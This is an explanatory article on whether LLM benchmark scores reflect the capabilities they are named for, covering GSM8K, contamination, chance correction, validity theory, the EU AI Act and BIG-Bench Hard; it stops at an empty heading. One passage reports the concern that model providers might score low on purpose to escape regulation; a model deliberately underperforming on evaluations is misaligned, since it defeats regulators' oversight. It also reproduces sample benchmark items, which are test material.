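# Construct validity of LLM benchmarks: whether scores reflect the capabilities their names claim

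## Benchmarks, scores and the capabilities they are named for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare large language models (LLMs). Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reasoning, coding or common sense, but they may not measure that ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score supports claims about the ability it is named after. The term comes from psychology. Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer it from people's answers and behaviour, and they can infer wrongly.

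Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Users and policymakers mostly care about the capability, such as whether a system can do mathematics well enough to file taxes or teach children. Its score on a set of problems matters to them only as evidence of that capability.

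### What a benchmark consists of

GSM8K is a useful example because it is simple and heavily studied. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total (72).

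*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon, or construct, is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The task is to answer short word problems in free text. The metric is exact match, so an answer is correct only if the model's final number equals the one in the answer key. The claim is what someone asserts based on the result, for instance that one model reasons better about mathematics than another.

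Any of these links can be weak. Word problems with a single numerical answer cover only a small part of mathematical reasoning and exclude proofs. They also test reading, and Cobbe and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to interpreting the question properly. Exact match ignores the working, so a model gets full credit for reaching the right number by flawed reasoning, which Cobbe and colleagues saw in some solutions. Scoring software usually extracts the last number in a response, so it may also miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Some of the problems may be faulty too; Cobbe and colleagues estimate that less than 2% have serious errors.

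### Three readings of one score

Readers can interpret a model's 95% score on GSM8K in three ways. The narrowest interpretation is that the model solved about 95% of the test problems. A broader one is that it would solve about 95% of other grade-school word problems. The broadest is that it is good at multi-step mathematical reasoning, the capability the benchmark is said to measure. Each broader interpretation needs additional evidence, but readers can easily move from the narrowest to the broadest without noticing.

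The main threat to generalizing from GSM8K problems to similar ones is contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on benchmark items or close equivalents. GSM8K is public, and a model that was trained on a problem may recall the answer instead of working it out. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect by commissioning 1,205 new problems, which they called GSM1k. They matched the new problems to the old on the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked whether people could tell them apart. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

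Accuracy fell by up to 8% on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The accuracy of the frontier models of the time barely changed. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. So in 2024 a GSM8K score was a fair guide to how well the best models solved similar problems, but it overstated how well some of the others did.

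An easier way to make similar problems is to change the names and numbers in the old ones. GSM-Symbolic made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, found that accuracy declined across 25 models, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. It also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, so harder arithmetic may explain some of the decline. With only 100 underlying problems, a real change could still miss significance. But GSM-Symbolic inferred that a capability was missing from results on similar problems, which is no safer than inferring that one is present.

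Whether a model can reason mathematically depends partly on what one counts as mathematical reasoning. GSM8K problems are meant to have answers, so the benchmark does not test whether a model notices that a question has none. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways and gave them to four models, all well behind the current best. The stronger models coped with rewording, typing errors and odd formatting, but all four did badly when a problem rested on an impossible premise, computing a number when they should have objected. GSM8K covers mathematical reasoning poorly if the definition includes objecting to such premises, but not necessarily if the definition is narrower. Accuracy scores cannot establish which definition is right.

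In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measures. Their example is a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Concluding that it could also answer textbook questions on linear algebra is a modest inference, but concluding that it reasons like a human expert is a very large one, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

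### Validity and reliability

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is supposed to reflect; in work on LLMs, the attribute belongs to models. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But a tester who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the student's finances should give a different result. The tester therefore needs evidence that fits anxiety and doesn't fit ambition. A benchmark with "reasoning"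 in its name is in much the same position, since there is no agreed direct measure of reasoning to check it against.

Several narrower terms describe the evidence. Reliability is how consistent a score is when the measurement is repeated. A model that gets 71% on a benchmark today should get close to 71% tomorrow. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree, so two mathematics benchmarks by different teams, in different formats, should rank models similarly. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same construct, so a mathematics benchmark should track other mathematics benchmarks more closely than it tracks a test of French vocabulary. Criterion validity is agreement with an outside measure, called the criterion. A coding benchmark has it if the models that score best also fix the most bugs in a company's real software.

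Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced convergent and discriminant validation in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and argued that a test needs both. They treated reliability and validity as two regions of one scale. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The methods should differ because two tests can agree just because they share a format or a scoring rule, which is called a method effect.

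A classic case of a failed label is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching subtests of an ordinary mental-alertness test at 0.31 to 0.48. The test therefore wasn't measuring a separate social ability. Two multiple-choice benchmarks for LLMs could also agree just because some models handle multiple choice better than others.

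A benchmark can be highly reliable and still not measure the capability it is named for. Suppose a test has 200 logic puzzles with two possible answers each, and the right answer is accidentally the longer one in 180 of them. A program that ignores the puzzles and always picks the longer answer scores 90% on every run, but this is no evidence of logical ability. If the answers were all the same length, the program could only guess and would score about 50%.

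### Correcting for chance

Fifty per cent sounds like half marks, but on a two-option test it is what a coin would get. The usual remedy is to rescale:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance performance then becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, adopted this kind of rescaling for its public leaderboard, as *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains. In *Raw results to normalized results*, the leaderboard's staff used the example of the murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over long stories. Each mystery offers two choices, so chance is 0.50. A model that answers 60% correctly has a corrected score of (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. The same 60% would give 0.47 on a test with four options per question and 0.56 on one with ten.

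Correcting for chance never changes the order of models on a single test with one fixed chance level. But it changes averages over several tests, and it matters when the number of options varies from question to question, which is why *MuseBench* (2026) applies it item by item. If 70% of the correct answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes", a model can score 70% by always answering "yes". *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore sets the chance level at the accuracy of the best constant answer. GSM8K scores hardly need correcting, because a random number is almost never the right answer.

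### Measuring agreement between tests

Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity all rest on correlations, and two kinds are in common use. Pearson's correlation works on the scores themselves. For models with scores x on one test and y on another, and with x̄ and ȳ as the averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the points lie close to a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation, written ρ (rho), is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the models. When there are no ties it simplifies to

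ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. That looks like strong agreement, but five models can stand in only 120 possible orders, and 8 of those give 0.80 or better. Pure luck would produce a figure this high about 7% of the time.

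The two coefficients can differ widely. Suppose five models score 10, 80, 81, 82 and 83 on one test, and 12, 83, 82, 81 and 80 on another. Pearson's r is 0.997, because both tests separate the one very weak model from the rest. Spearman's ρ is exactly 0, because the tests rank the four strong models in opposite orders. A high Pearson correlation across a mix of weak and strong models may therefore be little help to someone choosing among the strong ones.

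Neither coefficient is much use among the top models once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to separate them. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest, as a working definition, calling a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the ceiling. They add that faulty items may lower the effective ceiling. Zhang and colleagues noted that the best models had already passed 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, which left little room for improvement, and less if any problems were faulty. The order of the top models on such a test can depend on a handful of questions.

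### Scores in law and purchasing

Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote their proposal for the European Commission's research service because European law now gives benchmark scores a formal role. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and this classification places extra obligations on the model's provider. Regulators may judge those capabilities with technical tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". The Act also presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can itself designate a model as having systemic risk.

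Hobbhahn and colleagues propose combining scores on several public benchmarks into one weighted total, which a regulator would compare with a reference model's total. The weights would come from a statistical method used to look for a general capability behind all the scores. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues also considered that providers might score low on purpose to escape the rules. One deterrent they suggest is that customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model, so their safeguard relies partly on buyers treating scores as measures of capability.

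Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks fail to capture the risk that matters, the classification may become meaningless and give a false sense of security. The Act sets a demanding standard for these benchmarks, which, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". In testing terms, this standard requires criterion validity, and a high score on mathematics or coding problems does not meet it without evidence of what else the score predicts. Hobbhahn and colleagues only identify the most capable models, and leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying systemic risk.

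## What counts as an argument for validity, and what benchmark papers offer

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark named as a test of reasoning, and its developer claims the score shows that the model can reason. Psychologists have proposed three influential accounts of what would make such a claim valid, and each requires different evidence. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the three and recommends the oldest to AI researchers.

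### Three accounts of validity

The oldest of these accounts is Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account (from the Greek word for law). They held that scientists make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called the laws around a construct its nomological network. Some of these laws link the construct to other constructs, and others link it to observable things, so observations can show the theory to be wrong.

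The history of temperature measurement shows how a network grows. People first judged temperature by touch. The mercury column agreed roughly with touch, gave different observers the same reading and made other regularities, such as the melting points of materials, neater. Kinetic theory later explained why heat makes mercury expand. By then scientists trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first checked it against.

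A network for reasoning might include the predictions that models with high reasoning scores also do well on tests of planning, and that reasoning scores barely correlate with how many celebrity birthdays a model knows. On this account, a 90% score on a reasoning benchmark shows reasoning to the extent that such predictions hold. But people who use the word "reasoning" have to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't.

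They also wanted researchers to estimate the degree of a test's validity. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then a tentative lower bound on creativity's share of the variance is 0.60² = 36%, and the upper bound is 84%. Researchers could set bounds for a reasoning benchmark in the same way, using a test of recall in place of the arithmetic test.

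The inferential account applies validity to how people interpret and use scores, rather than to the test itself. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) describes validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores and the actions based on it. Freiesleben credits Michael Kane with refining this view. Under this account, someone who says that a 90% score shows reasoning has to justify each step of the argument explicitly: that the scoring was right, that the items represent a larger set of problems, that success on those problems carries over to reasoning elsewhere, and that the decision based on the score is sound. A score that is good enough for choosing a homework helper can therefore be inadequate for choosing a legal adviser.

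According to Messick, two faults can undermine such an argument. A test underrepresents its construct when it leaves out important parts of it. It has construct-irrelevant variance when something outside the construct affects the scores by making items either too hard for some test-takers (dense prose in a test of history) or too easy (a reading passage they already know). Contamination makes items too easy in this way. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards include it in a broader ability called "mathematical power".

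Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity. If a test harms people because of one of these two faults, the harm is a measurement problem, whereas unwelcome effects of accurate scores are a social policy problem.

The causal account is the simplest to state but the hardest to satisfy. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) call a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. On this account, the 90% score shows reasoning only if models have something that can properly be called reasoning and differences in it cause differences in scores. One might test this by disabling part of a model and checking whether the score falls as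 predicted.

Even a causal explanation of why one model outscores another may not explain how either works. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden point out that statistical models of differences between individuals don't support causal conclusions about processes within one individual. A study of 100 language models might trace differences in their scores to differences in reasoning ability without showing that any particular model reached its answers by reasoning.

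The accounts can disagree about the same benchmark. A reasoning benchmark's scores might correlate with tests of planning and deduction as theory predicts, and help a firm pick good models, even though the models succeed by matching each problem to a memorized solution. The network's predictions would then hold, and the firm would have a sound argument for its use of the scores. But on the causal account, the benchmark wouldn't be a valid test of reasoning unless that kind of matching counts as reasoning.

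### The case for nomological networks

Freiesleben rejects the causal account for LLMs mainly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. On this view, mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts do, offers the account little support because its results mostly concern narrow matters, such as where a model stores facts about Paris or how it adds numbers. A defender of the account could conclude that nobody can measure LLM capabilities at all, but Freiesleben finds that too restrictive because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

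One objection to the inferential account is that it gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Freiesleben therefore puts the meaning of the construct first, and would draw more on the inferential account when considering the legal and ethical uses of scores. The EU AI Act already gives benchmarks a legal use, so there is a good case for addressing both the meaning of the construct and the uses of scores now.

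Freiesleben describes how researchers would design a reasoning benchmark on this basis:

1. They write down the network before they write any questions. The example uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used account of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities above them and a general ability at the top. Reasoning is one of the broad capabilities. Its tasks include continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. The network also predicts that reasoning will rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
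2. They build a benchmark for each task. They check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task and, if people will use it to predict some practical result, that it does predict it.
3. They combine the task scores into a weighted average, compute it for many models and check whether it correlates with working memory and emotional intelligence as the network predicts.
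4. Where the results conflict with the predictions, they revise the benchmarks or the network.

Many benchmark makers start by writing a test of "reasoning" as a whole, which psychologists consider bad practice because it is easy to leave out important parts of the construct.

Borsboom has long doubted that nomological networks exist. In the doctoral dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom notes that several theorists asked to define intelligence each gave a slightly different answer, and calls psychologists' supposed networks "nomological sketchwork", too vague to fix the meaning of anything. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people many different tests, whereas researchers can easily run hundreds on a language model. That would provide enough data, but researchers would still need a theory that predicts which correlations a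 measure of reasoning should show.

AI researchers who adopt the nomological account would be following a recommendation that psychologists themselves have seldom followed. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing the networks with pragmatic theories, which researchers judge by how well they explain things.

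A harder objection is that CHC is a theory of human abilities. Freiesleben concedes that applying it to LLMs rests on a substantial assumption, but defends it as a mature starting point that keeps "reasoning" close to what people mean by it. Some studies suggest that LLMs combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory, which is unexpected under CHC. Either benchmark could be at fault, or the abilities of LLMs could be organized differently from ours. We can't tell which from the data alone, a difficulty philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem.

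Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But if the human theory is wrong for LLMs, researchers who do this risk discarding sound benchmarks until the remaining ones make LLMs look like people. One safeguard is to test working memory by several quite different methods before blaming either the benchmark or the theory. If the methods agree and the mismatch persists, the theory is more likely than the benchmark to be wrong.

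Defenders of the causal account also object that correlations alone can never establish validity. Freiesleben answers that any causal structure would normally produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the nomological network is at least a necessary condition. The nomological account is therefore more useful for rejecting validity claims than for confirming them. If a reasoning score correlates with nothing it should, the claim that it measures reasoning is doubtful, but even if the expected correlations appear, something other than reasoning may be producing them.

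### Causes and composites

When a benchmark has several parts, one ability may produce the scores on all of them, or the ability may be just a name for their total. Measurement specialists call the second kind of construct a composite. An example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. They give 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and add up the points. The total is a useful summary of the baby's condition even if no single hidden property produces all five signs.

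Now suppose instead that a single reasoning ability, η, causes the scores on the parts of a benchmark. With all scores on a standard scale, the score on part i is

xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ

where λᵢ, the loading, is the strength of the link between the ability and that part, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If the other influences on different parts are unrelated to each other and to η, the correlation between parts i and j is λᵢ × λⱼ. Two parts with loadings of 0.7 should correlate at 0.49. A correlation of 0.05 would be strong evidence against this theory. A composite makes no such prediction, because

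C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

is just a sum with weights w, and it exists whatever the correlations are. Weak correlations between the parts therefore count against a construct that is supposed to cause them, but not against a composite. Even in the causal case, researchers have to rule out duller explanations, such as unreliable scores or a sample of models that are all about equally good.

Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about tests of people. They advised against listing high correlations between items as evidence of validity unless the theory of the trait calls for them, and warned that high consistency may lower validity. A test of a broad ability could be highly consistent because it asks nearly the same question many times.

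The purpose of a composite score has to justify its weights, because they can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 90 on deduction and 30 on planning, and another scores 60 on both. With equal weights they tie at 60. If deduction counts double, the first model wins by 70 to 60. The ranking depends on the choice of weights, so neither result shows which model reasons better. A firm that needs deduction twice as much as planning has a reason to prefer the second weighting, but someone with other needs may not.

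Benchmark papers often leave unclear which kind of construct the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed treated the capability as made up of several parts and 36.5% as a single whole. Knowing that a capability has several parts doesn't show which kind of construct it is, because one underlying ability could still drive them all. In Freiesleben's design, the reasoning score is a weighted average of task scores, as in a composite, but CHC theory also predicts how that average should correlate with other abilities.

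### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim rather than the test. They first ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on questions from a certain textbook, or about a construct such as reasoning. For something directly measurable, they then ask whether the evaluation measured it or something else that is supposed to predict it. The answers determine which kinds of evidence matter most.

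GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. The most modest claim based on a GPQA score is that a model can answer questions of this kind. This claim needs evidence that the questions cover the three subjects properly (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings and formats (external validity). Having experts write the questions helps with coverage, although they may have left out some subfields.

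A claim that GPQA scores indicate how well models answer scientific questions in general also needs criterion validity. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence that the scores predict later performance on specialized assessments, and they suggest comparing GPQA scores with scores on real graduate examinations.

The claim that a high GPQA score shows general reasoning requires all of this and construct validity as well. Researchers would have to show that GPQA covers the main components of reasoning, that its scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and that they reflect more than specialist knowledge or memorized facts. Salaudeen and colleagues judged that none of these points had been established, but they considered only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, so later studies could fill some of the gaps. They also warn that reading too much into the score could lead employers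 to replace people with systems unsuited to the work.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that researchers need a nomological network to support claims about reasoning itself, and that AI research still lacks an explicit one. Without one, their framework is largely inferential and incomplete.

### What 445 benchmark papers contain

Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark makers argue for validity, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers accepted 445. In a check on 50 papers, the model wrongly excluded one of the nine that a person would have kept.

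Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. On average they gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement averaged 0.524. The average hides large differences between questions:

| What the reviewers recorded | Share | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines the capability | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions | 0.317 |
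| The authors offer evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| The authors compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 0.220 |
| The authors give a human baseline | 32.4% | 0.610 |
| The authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |

If 78.2% of papers define their capability and 52.2% of those definitions are widely accepted, only about 41% of papers have a definition that readers are likely to share. But reviewers often disagreed about what counts as a definition. They gave the same answer for 54% of the papers they both coded, which is less than the roughly 66% expected if each had said "yes" at random 78% of the time. The sample is small, but the 78.2% is clearly a loose estimate.

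The 53.4% is a generous figure because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Stronger evidence was rarer. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but most of these were benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting.

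However, the reviewers judged that 435 papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions and only 18 went beyond it, with high agreement (0.854). A benchmark's name is more likely to mislead readers than its paper's claims are, because 253 papers set out to measure only part of what their definition covers, and a reader who sees "reasoning" in the title may not learn which part.

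The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, benchmarks in specialist journals, and later validation by other researchers. More fundamentally, it examines how people designed and described benchmarks, not what the scores measure. A benchmark might track reasoning well even without a stated definition, and careful argument doesn't guarantee that it will. Finding out requires analyzing the scores, for example to see whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly.

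### Designing a benchmark by the checklist

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist, also available as an interactive web page. A made-up benchmark shows how the recommendations work. Each item describes five nurses, a week of shifts and a list of rules, and the model must determine who has to work on Thursday night. The designers want to call it a test of deductive reasoning.

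Benchmark designers who claim to measure reasoning first have to define it, perhaps as drawing conclusions that must follow from stated rules. It helps to say what the definition excludes, such as recalling the answer to a puzzle the model has seen before. If the definition has parts, such as combining rules and noticing that rules conflict, each part should get its own score.

The puzzles also require reading and a correctly formatted answer. The designers can test those skills separately, with rotas so simple that a single rule gives the answer. A model that fails these may be struggling with reading rather than reasoning. The designers can also allow another attempt when only the format was wrong. GSM8K's creators similarly gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not look like reasoning failures. Bean and colleagues would go further and let models answer with an arithmetic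 expression for the scoring software to evaluate.

The designers next choose the puzzles. Copying them from a book is convenient, but the book's author may have preferred puzzles with neat solutions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Success on it would not predict how models handle larger numbers. The designers could instead vary the number of nurses and rules systematically, draw puzzles at random within each combination, and word some of them in several ways. If they reuse old puzzles, they should say so and report how scores on the old and new ones differ.

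To limit contamination, the designers can keep some puzzles private, generate new ones with a program, and put a distinctive string of characters in the files so that developers can find and remove those files from their training data.

Suppose two models then score 78% and 74% on 400 puzzles. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.78 × 0.22)/400 + (0.74 × 0.26)/400] ≈ 0.030

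or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point lead runs from about −2 to +10, so the lead could be luck. Since both models answered the same puzzles, comparing them puzzle by puzzle would usually give a more precise result.

The designers should also read the wrong answers. If most errors on long rotas come from overlooking a rule near the beginning, the benchmark may measure attention to long texts more than deduction. Cronbach and Meehl recommended the same check for tests of mathematical competence, where a low score means something different if students often misread the questions. Bean and colleagues fault GSM8K for lacking this analysis, although they consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics.

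Finally, the designers have to justify the benchmark's name. They can compare its scores with those on other tests of deduction and explain any differences. If they want hospitals to use it when buying scheduling software, they also need to test the models on real rotas, where the rules are incomplete and nurses call in sick.

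## BIG-Bench Hard: what its tasks test

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of 23 tasks that developers often use as a stress test for reasoning, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), a report on a family of small models, lists BBH under "Reasoning". But the researchers who put BBH together chose tasks on which the language models of 2022 did worse than people, rather than starting from a definition of reasoning.

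### Choosing the tasks

The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors, on subjects ranging from physics and logic puzzles to social bias. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* that BBH's creators discarded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no scores from human raters, or a scoring rule other than multiple choice or exact match. The creators also discarded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. According to Kearns, they then drew up to 250 questions at random from each subtask, for a total of 6,511.

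Most of these rules only make the benchmark practical to run and score. The comparison with human raters is what determines the kinds of tasks in BBH, and it depends on what models could do in 2022. It removed any demanding test of reasoning that a model had already mastered and kept tasks that models failed for other reasons, such as a poor understanding of humor. The same rule applied to today's models would probably leave a much shorter list, although the meaning of "reasoning" hasn't changed.

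The rule's comparison with people should filter out some faulty tasks, because a wrong answer key lowers human scores as well as models' scores. And if people do well on a task and models don't, the models must lack something, though the rule doesn't identify what. But choosing tasks for their low model scores tends to exaggerate later progress, because some of those scores will have been low through bad luck or trouble with the answer format.

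The resulting mixture is odd for a test of reasoning. In "hyperbaton", the model must recognize that "terrible rubber ship" is better English than "rubber terrible ship". In "ruin names", it picks the funniest small change to the name of a band or film (for "whitesnake", the answer is "whitesnape"). In "causal judgement", it predicts how a typical person would answer a question about a story. In one story, a man decides to shoot his neighbour, fires wildly and hits him only because the bullet bounces off a boulder. The question is whether he shot his neighbour intentionally. The keyed answer, "no", represents popular opinion, and many philosophers would debate whether it is right.

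Some items are also flawed. Kearns reproduces a film-recommendation question that lists "Tetsuo" and "the Ironman" as separate options, though they appear to be two halves of one title, the Japanese film *Tetsuo: The Iron Man*. The error gives the question an extra option but doesn't change the right answer, *The Princess Bride*.

### Logic, usage and bookkeeping

Three of the tasks show how different the required skills are. In "Boolean expressions", the model works out whether a logical formula is true or false. One item is

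not ( ( not not True ) )

The innermost part, "not True", is False, so "not not True" is True, and the outermost "not" makes the whole expression False. This is deduction in a narrow but clear sense, because a solver needs to know what "not", "and" and "or" mean and in which order to apply them, but needs no knowledge of the world.

"Snarks" tests sarcasm detection by asking the model to pick the sarcastic sentence from two nearly identical ones. In one item, the sarcastic sentence is "Yes, because having interests and actively researching them is a huge waste", and the other ends in "a huge deal". The question includes a dictionary definition of sarcasm, but the solver also has to know that most people approve of having interests, and that "Yes, because..." often introduces a remark the speaker doesn't mean. A correct answer could come from informal reasoning about the speaker's intentions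 or equally from familiarity with how people write online, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

In "Tracking shuffled objects", each step is trivial and the main difficulty is keeping track. For example, Alice has a yellow ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. The solver must say which ball Bob has at the end. After the first swap Alice has pink and Claire yellow; after the second Alice has blue and Bob pink; after the third Bob has yellow. A clever solver can make this easier by working backwards, since Bob's last ball came from Claire, who had got it from Alice.

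A model that improved only at sarcasm could therefore gain as much in its BBH average as one that improved only at tracking balls. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real scores when they divided the tasks roughly into algorithmic ones, such as Boolean expressions, and more traditional language tasks. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, had a high average when it wrote out its reasoning, but large gains on the algorithmic tasks offset mediocre gains, and some losses, on the language tasks.

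BBH contains one pair of tasks that could serve as a small validity check, "Boolean expressions" and "Web of lies", which puts Boolean logic into words. In one example, Fidel is truthful. Jerry says so, and Vina vouches for Jerry. Millicent calls Vina a liar, and Raymond calls Millicent one. The question is whether Raymond tells the truth, and the answer is yes. If both tasks measure logic, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on Snarks. Kearns ran a factor analysis on scores from BBH's tasks, which examines such patterns across all of them at once.

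### What an average over these tasks means

The tasks also differ in how many points a model can get by guessing. The figures below cover the 19 tasks that Kearns analysed from Hugging Face's leaderboard, where every question was multiple choice.

| Options | Tasks | Chance score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Boolean expressions, causal judgement, formal fallacies, hyperbaton, navigate, Snarks, sports understanding, web of lies | 50% |
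| 3 | Disambiguation | 33% |
| 4 | Temporal sequences | 25% |
| 5 | Penguins in a table | 20% |
| 6 | Date understanding, film recommendation, ruin names | 17% |
| 7 | Logical deduction, tracking shuffled objects | 14% |
| 11 | Geometric shapes | 9% |
| 18 | Reasoning about coloured objects | 6% |
| 19 | Object counting | 5% |

Some questions, such as the three-ball puzzle, offer fewer options than their task's figure implies, so the true chance levels are a little higher. Even on these figures, a model that guessed on every question would average about 30%, so a raw average of 65% is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

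Averaging raw scores can also hide which model has learned more. Suppose model A gets 50% on web of lies and 70% on object counting, while model B gets 70% and 50%, so both average 60%. Correcting for chance gives A 0% and 68%, an average of 34%, and B 40% and 47%, an average of 44%.

A raw average also gives more influence to tasks with more answer options, regardless of how much reasoning they need. Eight of the 19 tasks (42%) have two options, but a model can rise only from 50% to 100% on each of them, so they account for just 30% of the total possible improvement over chance. The leaderboard adjusted its BBH scores for these differences in chance accuracy, but this doesn't make tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking swapped balls equally hard. Kearns found in an earlier analysis that the task a question came from still had a significant effect on scores.

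### Right answers by another route

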